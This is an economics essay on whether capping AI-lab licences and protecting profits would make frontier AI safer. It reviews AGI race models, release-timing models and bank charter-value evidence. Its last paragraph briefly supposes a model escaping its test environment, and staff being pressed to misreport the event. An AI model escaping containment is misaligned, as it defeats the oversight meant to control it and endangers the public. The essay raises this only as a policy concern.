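*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people do. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts them toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

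Their most useful result for the question of protected profits is that when each firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Extra resources per firm make AGI safer when it comes if there are fewer firms than a critical number, and more dangerous if there are more.

Firms expect to gain from AGI on average if there are fewer of them than the critical number, but if there are more, they expect to lose and race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

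Racing to build AGI can be rational for each firm even when all of them would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that built it and nothing to the others. The winner of the race then loses $20 billion on average, while every other firm loses $60 billion on average, so each firm would rather win than let a rival win.

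This model gives the best theoretical support for the hope that licence rents would pay for safety. Extra money doesn't change the choices of a profit-seeking lab that can already borrow all it needs, but the firms in this model have limited resources. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, a larger budget leads them to make AGI safer as well as build it sooner. Dziuda therefore suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

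Applying this to a cap on licences raises two difficulties. Chips and skilled researchers limit frontier labs at least as much as money does, and a licence would not create more of either. It would only let the licensed labs take over what the excluded ones had been using. The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured the critical number for the real industry. If it were three, and a government cut the field from six labs to four and let profits rise, the extra money would increase the danger, although having fewer labs would still help.

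Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public developer can help under some conditions. A government lab built for safety could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down. It could do this even though it adds a competitor, so a lab's goals can matter more than the number of labs.

### What a lab gives up by waiting a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a racing lab will accept the delay. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, a lab splits its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses the share x that goes to capability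 research. It reaches the end of the period at date T(x), which is earlier when x is larger.

Going faster leaves less time for safety research to produce results before models become dangerous. Gan writes H(x) for the total hazard over the period if every lab chooses x, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H(x)). Slower development also carries a risk, because it means more months of living with dangerous models. In the calibrated model, the benefit of extra knowledge outweighs the risk from those additional months.

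The remaining symbols are these:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a lab values profit less if it arrives a month later.
- B is the base stake, the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize.
- Π is the prize, the extra profit for the lab that ends up leading the market.
- κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^κ.
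- V is the value of a month, the amount by which total hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer.

Lab n wins the prize with probability pₙ and has the expected payoff

Uₙ = e^(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (Πpₙ + B).

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, the second is the discount for waiting, and the third is what the lab expects to receive if it survives.

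Now suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers taking an extra month. Its own models account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by V/N. Against this, its profits arrive a month later, which costs it a proportion r of their value. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 1/N by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by Π, and dividing by the lab's expected stake of Π/N + B, gives the loss as a proportion: κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)]. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying through by N gives the condition

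V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay must exceed. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, the threshold is only r. All the labs wait together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and together they count the whole reduction in hazard.

For the main example, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and the prize at three times the base stake. He sets κ at 0.075, which means a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, the hurdle is then 8.3% a month. Ordinary discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5. The results for different numbers of labs are illustrative, not forecasts.

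| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three-lab race is an assumption of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. He then chose κ to make the formula match these figures. The other cases are informative because they show how far the results differ from this one.

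These results suggest that a modest cap would do little. Five labs race as fast as four, because in both cases each lab puts the maximum of 95% into speed and the rest into safety research. Going from five labs to three therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by only six percentage points, from 81% to 75%. A common rule for the same three labs lowers it by 69 points. Even a common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would reduce the probability to 47%, which is lower than in a race between two labs.

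These results depend heavily on the size of the danger. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the three labs stop at a value of 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the probability by 21 points. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs beyond the assumed speed, so no strength of contest can explain why they would choose it. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure used in the model, but a reader who shares them has reason to give the table less weight.

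In the high-danger example, the contest for the prize adds more risk than the hazard externality does. If the labs still ignored harm to one another but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest stayed and each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%. The contest matters less in the version with 25% danger, where the hazard externality explains, on average, more of the gap between a race and a common rule.

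### Protected profits can raise or lower the hurdle

A licence would change the labs' profits as well as their number, and the two kinds of profit have opposite effects in Gan's formula. The calculations below apply the formula to cases not in the paper.

Keep three labs, keep the prize at 3 units, and double the base stake from 1 unit to 2. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) falls from 3/6 to 3/9, and the hurdle becomes

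0.75% + 7.5% × 2 × 1/3 = 5.75% a month.

That is most of the way to the two-lab hurdle of 5.0%, without removing a lab. Nearby cases in the paper suggest that capability research would fall from 50% of computing power to between 11% and 25%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to between 53% and 66%. This is because a lab that will do well even as a runner-up has more to lose by rushing and proportionally less to gain by winning.

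If the prize doubles to 6 units while the base stake stays at 1, the hurdle rises to about 10.75%, slightly above that of a four-lab race. If both double, the hurdle stays at 8.3%. In this model, protected profits affect safety only if they change the ratio between what the leader gets and what every surviving lab keeps.

A cap on the number of labs can also cancel its own benefit if it raises the prize relative to the base stake. Moving from four labs to three lowers the hurdle from 10.6% to 8.3%, but the hurdle returns to 10.6% if that ratio nearly doubles. The ratio would have to rise to about 3.6 times its original level to cancel the benefit of moving from five labs to three.

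A real cap would add to the base stake, the prize or both, depending on what the excluded labs' customers did. If they spread evenly among the licensed labs, and each licensee could count on keeping them for years, most of the extra profit would go into the base stake. If they all went to whichever model was best that month, most of it would go into the prize. Frontier AI has some customers of both kinds. Companies that have built products around one lab's model find it hard to leave, but many programmers can switch models from a menu. The base stake overlaps with charter value, although Gan's labs can lose it only through a catastrophe, not through a regulator's decision.

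### What happens when the assumptions change

The hurdle rises with the number of labs partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are. Each of five labs is therefore responsible for a fifth of it. This assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is odd, because a fifth lab training dangerous models would presumably add to the total.

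If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, equal to its share in the three-lab example, the formula gives hurdles of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A lab is then no hastier when there are five labs than when there are two. In the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, the total risk still rises with the number of labs because more of them could have an accident. Under this assumption, a cap on the number of labs would make the world safer by removing sources of accidents, but the remaining labs might invest no more in safety than before.

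The model also covers only the part of safety investment that consists of delay. Safety research stays at 5% of computing power, except in separate tests that impose a larger share on every lab, so the model cannot show whether protected profits would lead a lab to hire more safety researchers. It also leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff period out of a lab's payoff. A real lab earning billions of dollars a month from its current AI model might be in less of a hurry to replace it, or might need the money to pay for the next one.

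If safety research improved, racing labs would use some of the improvement to go faster, so the risk would fall by less than it would at their original speed. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability would only fall to 66%. A government that protected labs' profits to fund safety would face the same problem, even if the labs spent the money as intended.

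The model also assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power, so removing a lab removes its chips from the race. Under a cap, the remaining labs would in practice buy or rent many of those chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for this by fixing the industry's total resources, and they still find that fewer firms are safer. But how the remaining labs use the extra resources then depends on whether there are more or fewer of them than the critical number.

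The most surprising result in Gan is that full openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, because each discovery would move all of them forward together. Each lab's research would also affect the whole industry's hazard and arrival date in the same proportion, so the lab would give danger and benefit exactly the same relative weight as a common rule does. The hurdle would fall to r, and average capability research would fall to 0.06% of computing power. The condition would no longer depend on the number of labs, so ten open labs would be as cautious as three.

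Actual releases fall well short of the full disclosure in Gan's model. A lab that publishes its findings three months late keeps a three-month head start, and a lab that releases its AI model may keep the research for the next one secret. Gan's model also leaves out foreign labs, which would read the publications too. Its labs still compete for a prize after publishing everything, although speed no longer affects who wins, but a real lab that gave away every discovery might have little profit left to win. A small group of licensed labs could perhaps solve part of this problem by sharing findings only with one another, since the licence would stop domestic newcomers from using anything that leaked. The labs would have to trust each other's disclosures, and competition authorities would want to check that they weren't also colluding.

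### When rivals hold back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon expressed support. The models so far don't explain very well why labs that say they want to slow down don't do it. The obvious reason is that a lab that slows alone loses ground, but how its rivals would react also matters.

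According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of labs, N, and the ratio of the prize to the base stake, Π/B. Near the point where all labs race at the same speed, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and they speed up if it is smaller. That threshold is 0 for two labs, so when one slows down, the other always has an incentive to do the same. The threshold rises to 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, which means that with five labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than 15 times the base stake.

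A small group has the advantage that when one lab cuts its capability research, the others cut theirs too, though the effect is limited. When one of three labs in the main example almost stops this research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction achieved by applying the same limit to all three labs.

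*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, and a firm can develop its models at a speed of at most 1. There is no danger unless the more capable firm goes beyond the level that safety knowledge can handle, which creates a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

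The outcome depends on λ, which in the simplest case is the constant rate of disaster once a firm has gone beyond the safe level:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace from a level start, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not.

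Each of the two boundaries is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to the safe speed. If both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), so they prefer slowing down together when the danger they avoid is greater than that. If only one firm slows down, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a danger of 0.9. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace. But if the rival is committed to racing, the leader would receive 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by trying to slow down, compared with 0.3448 by racing straight away. Slowing down would lose it about 1.5%, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down too. The same two firms facing the same danger can therefore end up either racing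 or moving at the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier. Higher profits do not if they rise by the same proportion for both firms. Firms lose only their profits in a disaster, so the gain from racing and the loss from a disaster grow together. This matches the earlier calculation, in which doubling both the prize and the base stake changed nothing. A secure licence might still help by making firms more patient, because a lab that expects new competitors to erode its profits within a few years has less reason to protect its later profits. Patience favours pacing when the danger grows as capability moves further ahead of safety.

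Business taken from rivals has a different effect in this model than in the others. With constant danger and α and g unchanged, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the point at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25. When most of one firm's gain comes at the other's expense, the two gain little by racing together, so they give up little by agreeing to slow down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for some months before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival can't quickly close. At intermediate levels of danger, labs can sustain pacing only if rivals discover such development soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the labs to report on unreleased models. These evaluators would help the labs trust each other as well as inform the regulator, and they would have fewer labs to monitor if the number of labs were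 smaller.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms, so it cannot show how quickly restraint breaks down as labs are added. Its encouraging result about danger also conflicts with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In that model, the region grows as the catastrophe becomes worse, so greater danger makes racing more likely.

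The disagreement comes largely from what happens to a firm that holds back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the winner takes almost all the benefit and a follower still shares in the catastrophe, so holding back does not protect a firm. In Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that pace their development together avoid the danger completely and both stay profitable. Real labs are somewhere in between. A licence that guaranteed runners-up a good business would move labs toward the second situation with respect to their licensed rivals, but it would not reduce an American lab's fear of losing to a Chinese one.

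### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Labs also have to decide when to release a model they have already built. Choi and colleagues analyse this decision for two firms over two periods, where each firm's model may be unsafe. A firm can release its model in the first period and learn from the outcome whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. If only one firm releases early and its model is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

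In an example built on their formulas, a safe model earns 1 unit in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1 unit in liability, and private tests would reveal with certainty whether a model is safe. The firm that enters first keeps 90% of the market if its rival joins later, and the two models' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

- If each model has a 52% chance of being unsafe, immediate release loses 0.04 units on average in the first period, but the head start is worth 0.14. Both firms release immediately.
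- If the chance is 60%, immediate release loses 0.20 and the head start is worth 0.11. A firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait. But if it expects the rival to release, it would have only half the market and half the loss, 0.10, so it releases too.
- If the chance is 70%, the loss is 0.40 and the head start is worth 0.08. Both firms wait for the tests.

In all three cases the two firms would earn more in total by waiting. Choi and colleagues call the 60% case a race driven by the "fear of missing out", because each firm releases early only because it thinks the other will. A government could stop that race by convincing each firm that its rival would wait. In the 52% case, the government would have to change the payoffs or forbid early release, since each firm would release early whatever the other did.

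When tests are perfect, similar models make the rush worse. If two labs use much the same methods, it is more likely that both models are safe and the labs end up competing for the same customers, which makes a head start worth more. A cap that left three labs copying one another's methods could have this effect, although a cap wouldn't necessarily lead to copying.

Competition can also make firms wait longer than would maximize their joint profits. If private tests are unreliable and the models are similar, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own model, so each firm would like the other to release first. As the probability that models are unsafe increases, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that probability is high enough, neither competing nor cooperating firms release early.

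Waiting for a rival to release first hurts the firms' profits, but the public may be better off, because an early release is an experiment on them. When a catastrophe would harm society much more than it harms the firm, Choi and colleagues find that the best outcome is usually for neither firm to release in the first period. A cap on the number of labs that removed the incentive to wait could therefore make some dangerous releases happen sooner.

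A single lab would have no rival to beat and nobody to learn from, but it could still release a model too early. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's timing matches society's interest only if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and consumers gain $4 for every dollar of profit, the lab should be liable for $20 billion. With less liability, it would release too early.

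## Bank charters and the licence as something to lose

Liability deters a lab only up to the amount it can pay. If the lab is licensed, the state can also revoke its licence, and the lab would lose the future profits that come with it. The value of those profits is called charter value, or franchise value in some banking papers. Economists have studied the incentive to protect it mainly in banks, which need a charter from the state and whose owners can profit from risks that fall largely on other people.

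### How much a licence must be worth

Suppose a lab could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before it finishes testing. The early release adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that makes the lab lose its licence, so on average the lab gives up 5% of what the licence is worth. If it cares only about profit, it will finish the tests before release only if the licence is worth more than $40 billion.

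The state might not revoke the licence after every accident. If it does so half the time, the early release adds only 2.5 points to the chance of losing the licence, and the threshold rises to $80 billion. In general, a lab gambles if

G > p × q × V,

where G is the gain from the gamble, p is the added chance of an accident, q is the chance that an accident leads to revocation, and V is the value of the licence.

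In the earlier example of a cap at three labs, each licence was worth about $70 billion. Losing that much deters this gamble if revocation is certain, but not if it happens half the time. If the licence conditions added $4 billion a year to each lab's costs, the licence would be worth about $30 billion and would not deter the gamble even if revocation were certain. With five labs under an open licence, each licence would be worth about $5 billion.

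The $70 billion figure assumes that the rent lasts forever and that investors discount future profits at 10% a year. At 20%, the licence is worth $35 billion. If the discount rate is 10% but the lab expects foreign or downloadable models to compete the rent away after five years, the licence is worth about $27 billion. Investors in such a fast-moving industry could easily hold either view, so a cap might create a lot of profit today without creating much charter value.

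### A bank that can gamble

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) sets out the standard model of this incentive. In each period a bank decides how much interest to offer depositors and then invests their money. A prudent investment pays a fixed return. A gamble pays more if it succeeds but less on average. If the gamble fails, the bank can't repay its depositors, so the regulator closes it and the deposit insurer pays for the losses. The regulator sees how the investment turned out, but not which kind the bank chose.

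The bank invests prudently if

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV_P.

Here π_G and π_P are the expected one-period profits from gambling and from prudence, and θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds. V_P is the value of a bank that always invests prudently, and δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. This is the same rule as for the lab, with revocation certain after every failure.

An invented example illustrates how competition can lead a bank to gamble. The bank has $100 of deposits, which it can put into a prudent investment that returns $110 or a gamble that returns $120 with 85% probability and $40 otherwise. The gamble returns $108 on average. A dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today.

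- If the bank owes savers $104, it earns $6 by being prudent and $13.60 on average by gambling, so the gamble gains it $7.60. Its future profits are worth $54, and a 15% chance of losing them costs it $8.10. It invests prudently.
- If competition forces it to pay savers $105, it earns $5 by being prudent and $12.75 by gambling, a gain of $7.75. Its future profits are now worth only $45, and the chance of losing them costs $6.75. It gambles.

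The extra dollar of interest hardly changed the appeal of the gamble. It mattered because it cut the bank's future profits by a sixth.

Regulators usually respond to this problem with capital requirements, which make the owners put in some of their own money. Suppose the bank that owes $105 must add $20 of capital, which its owners could otherwise have invested at 12%. They now lose their own money if the gamble fails, so the gain from gambling falls to $6.15. The expected loss of future profits is $6.21, slightly more than the gain, so the bank chooses the prudent investment. But if the owners could have earned 20% elsewhere, the requirement makes the bank so much less profitable that the expected loss of future profits is only $4.05. The bank then gambles, and its gain exceeds the expected loss by more than it did when the bank had no capital.

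Hellmann and colleagues call the first influence the capital-at-risk effect and the second the franchise-value effect. In their full model, a high enough capital requirement can still prevent gambling, partly because banks with higher costs offer savers less interest. They show that combining a lower requirement with a ceiling on deposit interest can always make banks or savers better off without making anyone worse off.

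The ceiling on deposit interest helps because, without it, a bank can offer slightly more interest than its rivals, take their depositors, and gamble with the larger sum. Hellmann and colleagues point out that limiting the number of banks raises charter value but doesn't stop this. A cap on the number of AI labs would have the same weakness, since licensed labs could still try to take one another's customers by releasing sooner. A common rule on release speed would work more like the interest ceiling.

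The paper also suggests that the government could charge a licence fee large enough to keep out newcomers, who would erode charter value if entering banking were too cheap. A bank that has paid the fee can't get it back by behaving badly, and it still has all its future profits to lose. By the same logic, a government could make a cap less generous to the licensed labs by auctioning AI licences, which would collect much of the rent in advance without weakening the deterrent. An auction works less well if the winner borrows the money to pay, because its lenders would then bear part of the loss.

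### What happened when American banks lost protection

The United States had insured bank deposits at a flat rate since the 1930s, which gave banks a reason to take risks at the insurer's expense, but serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that charter value had kept banks careful until growing competition reduced it, and that banks then took riskier positions and held less capital. The 1988 working-paper version tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, comparing them with one another and over time.

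Keeley found that banks' risk rose as their charter values fell. This fits the theory, but it is hard to tell from the data which change caused the other. A bank with bad loans is worth less to investors, so some banks may have had low values because they had already taken too much risk. High inflation and the end of the ceilings on deposit interest also affected banks during this period, and not only through competition.

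Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. They found that charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but had a weaker effect later, after it had risen a good deal. They think the effect weakened because banks had come to hold much more capital, and because lenders and supervisors had started to penalize banks for taking risks. If so, charter value matters most where other safeguards are weak, as they are in AI today. A government able to build good supervision would then gain less from protecting labs' profits.

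### A natural experiment at 6,000 inhabitants

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a better way to separate cause from effect. In the late nineteenth century, the founders of a national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a town just over that size, based on the most recent census. When a new census put a town over the line, new banks there needed twice as much capital, while existing banks kept their old terms. If those existing banks then behaved differently from banks in towns just below the line, the likely reason was their new protection from competitors.

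Another advantage of the period is that banks had no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to them in a crisis, as the same economists explain in Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019). So owners could not expect a rescue, and they could lose personal property, up to the book value of their shares, on top of their investment.

The study covers the decades after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. More than 95% of its towns had only one or two national banks, so it is mostly about whether a second or third competitor would arrive. The published results, as Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth*, report them, were these for towns just over the line, compared with towns just under it:

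- Over ten years, 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks entered per town.
- Existing banks' lending grew by 12 to 15 percentage points less.
- Existing banks were about eight percentage points less likely to fail.

Slides that Carlson and colleagues presented in 2020 also show that equity, the owners' own money, funded a larger share of the protected banks' assets, by four to five percentage points against an average of 36%.

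The direction of the effect on failures is more convincing than its size. The estimate was six percentage points in the slides, about five in Carlson and colleagues' 2019 draft, and one in their 2018 draft, which used only the 1880 census and looked at failures around the financial panic of 1893. Only 3% or 4% of banks in the later samples failed in a decade, so protection can't have lowered a typical bank's failure rate by five points or more. Banks just under the line must have failed unusually often. The estimate in the slides relies on about 1,100 observations close to the line, which would include only about 33 failures at the average rate.

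Calef and colleagues, who checked the study for the Institute for Replication, reproduced all the results except for a small discrepancy caused by a coding error. Most findings held up when they changed the method. But some depended on which towns they included, and the estimates in three tables generally lost statistical significance when they discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Discarding extreme values makes no difference to a yes-or-no outcome like failure, so this loss of significance probably affects the findings on lending and the local economy more than the one on safety. Some results also changed when they controlled for past values of the outcome, although this sometimes left them with far fewer observations.

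Lending slowed as soon as the census came out, before any newcomer would have had time to open, and it slowed even in towns where no new bank arrived over the decade. Existing banks had apparently been lending more to discourage competitors, and stopped once the law discouraged them instead. If AI labs rush releases partly to discourage newcomers, a cap could slow them as soon as they believed it would last. The protection also had a drawback, because farm output per person was lower in the towns with less lending.

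This is the best evidence that restricting entry can make firms more careful, and the number of banks was close to the number of labs an AI cap might leave. But the owners of these banks knew they would be ruined if their bank failed.

### Why fewer banks can also mean more risk

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that the usual theory leaves out the borrowers. With few competitors, a bank charges more for loans. A business that pays more interest keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it prefers a riskier one that might pay much more. The bank's market power therefore makes its loans riskier. Boyd and de Nicoló also reviewed the evidence that competition makes banks riskier and called it "mixed".

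Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, combined this mechanism with one that works in the opposite direction. Borrowers who repay their loans also pay interest, and the bank can use that interest to cover losses on loans that go bad. If r is the interest rate on loans and λ is the share of a bad loan that the bank loses, the bank fails when the proportion of bad loans exceeds

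r/(r + λ).

Suppose a bank has no capital and pays depositors no interest. If it charges 5% interest and loses 45% of each bad loan, it survives as long as no more than 10% of its loans go bad. If competition cuts the interest rate to 3%, that limit falls to 6.25%. Lower rates make each borrower less likely to default, but they also leave the bank with less interest income to cover its losses.

Boyd and de Nicoló assumed that all loans default together. In that case there is no interest from repaid loans to cover the losses, and more competition always makes banks safer. When loans default partly independently, Martinez-Miera and Repullo generally find a U-shaped relationship between the number of banks and their risk of failure. Adding a competitor to a very concentrated market makes banks less likely to fail, but beyond some number of banks each new one makes them more likely to fail. The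 U-shape remains when the model includes charter value.

A government can't use the U-shape in banking to decide how many AI labs to license, because the safest number depends on features of bank loans that have no clear equivalent in AI. Most of the danger from a frontier model comes from what the lab builds and how it releases it, not from customers who take bigger risks because they pay more. The cushion that profits provide against losses is a slightly closer parallel, since a profitable lab can pay for an accident and stay in business. But when a bank fails, the failure itself is a large part of the harm, whereas a lab can survive an accident that does enormous damage to everyone else.

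*Interest Rates, Market Power, and Financial Stability* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2026) examines how interest rates affect how carefully banks monitor their loans. In a version of the model where banks can lose their charters, higher rates reduce charter value, which makes banks less careful. Higher rates also lead banks to rely more on their owners' capital, which makes them more careful. The loss of charter value matters more in concentrated markets. A licensed oligopoly in AI would probably face the same problem. In the earlier figures, the licence was worth $70 billion, enough to deter the gamble, but its value fell below the $40 billion threshold when investors' discount rate doubled.

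Across banking as a whole, research finds almost no average relationship between competition and stability. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) rechecked an earlier review of 31 studies and added 35 more, for a total of 1,360 estimates. After allowing for other influences, the average correlation was between −0.001 and −0.009, depending on how the studies were weighted. By a common standard in economics, even a correlation of 0.07 is small.

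An average near zero could hide real effects that cancel out, as they would if the relationship were U-shaped. Many of the studies also measure competition by banks' market shares or profit margins, which can change for reasons unrelated to barriers to entry. So the review doesn't refute the finding from the nineteenth-century towns, but it makes it hard to argue that firms are generally safer when protected from competition.

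### Would an accident cost a lab its licence?

When a bank can't repay its depositors, its owners usually lose it, even if no one blames them. But a lab could cause a serious accident and remain solvent, so it would lose its licence only if officials chose to revoke it. They would have to decide while the lab's lawyers disputed the cause of the accident and its customers asked for the service to continue.

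A cap on licences raises the value of each one but probably makes revocation less likely, because hospitals, software companies and government agencies might all depend on one of three labs. If the lab expects to keep its licence after three accidents out of four, the licence must be worth $160 billion to deter the $2 billion gamble.

A cap could still increase deterrence even if it made revocation less likely. In the invented example, a licence was worth $70 billion with three labs and $5 billion with five. Even if revocation were certain with five labs, the three-lab licence would deter more as long as the chance of revocation was above about 7%. But if the chance were close to that, the licence would deter labs only from taking risks for small gains. At 10%, a lab would accept an added 5% chance of an accident for any gain above $350 million.

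Banks show how hard it is for a government to promise that it won't rescue a large firm. A 1991 American law allowed regulators to protect a failing bank's uninsured creditors only if the bank's collapse would seriously damage the economy or the financial system. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the deposit insurer's directors and the Treasury secretary had to agree. According to Furlong and Kwan, the law arguably made it clearer to investors that the largest banks would get help, which could have increased how much those banks benefited from the expectation of a rescue. Because that benefit can raise a bank's market value, a high value may reflect an expected rescue and so be poor evidence that the firm is afraid to fail.

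The state could rescue a lab by keeping its models running under new management while letting its shareholders lose everything, which would preserve most of the deterrent. Whether anyone believes the state would do this depends on the terms of the licence.

Frontier labs already have a great deal to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives valuations from around March 2025 of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. If an accident were certain to close either company, both valuations would be high enough to deter the $2 billion gamble, even with no cap on the number of labs. But the labs have no licence that the state could revoke. An open licence would provide one, and it would be easier to revoke than a capped one because other companies could take the lab's place. Protected rents would give the labs more to lose, but labs this valuable may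 already have enough at stake without them.

A large technology company, by contrast, could lose its licence to build frontier models and still have its other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would lose the value of the licence but keep its search engine and advertising business.

### Dangers that nobody can see in advance

The rule for when a lab gambles uses the lab's own estimate of the danger. If the true added chance of an accident is 5% but the lab believes it is 1%, the licence must be worth $200 billion, rather than $40 billion, to deter the gamble. Bankers can learn from centuries of bank failures, but no lab has yet caused a catastrophe, so lab managers have to rely on theory, tests and smaller incidents. Trout thinks founders in a young industry are especially likely to be overconfident, and that competition makes this worse because the company most optimistic about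 a risk is often the one that takes it.

Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose the early release lets a foreign government steal the model, but nobody finds out for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, losing a $40 billion licence in five years is equivalent to losing only about $25 billion today. The managers who approved the release may also have left by then and kept their bonuses.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by revoking licences for unsafe conduct, without waiting for harm. The deterrent would then depend on the chance of catching the lab. A 5% chance of losing a $70 billion licence is an expected loss of $3.5 billion, enough to deter a lab from skipping tests to gain $2 billion. The more valuable the licence, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter the lab. The regulator in Hellmann and colleagues' model can't revoke a charter for unsafe conduct, because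 it learns only whether the bank has failed.

But a lab with a valuable licence also has more reason to hide its mistakes. If reporting that a model had escaped its test environment could cost the company $70 billion, employees would face great pressure to call the event something else. A small lab with little charter value would have less to lose by reporting it. Regulators need those reports to learn which dangers are real, so even if a valuable licence deters accidents, it could make it harder for them to understand the ones that still happen.

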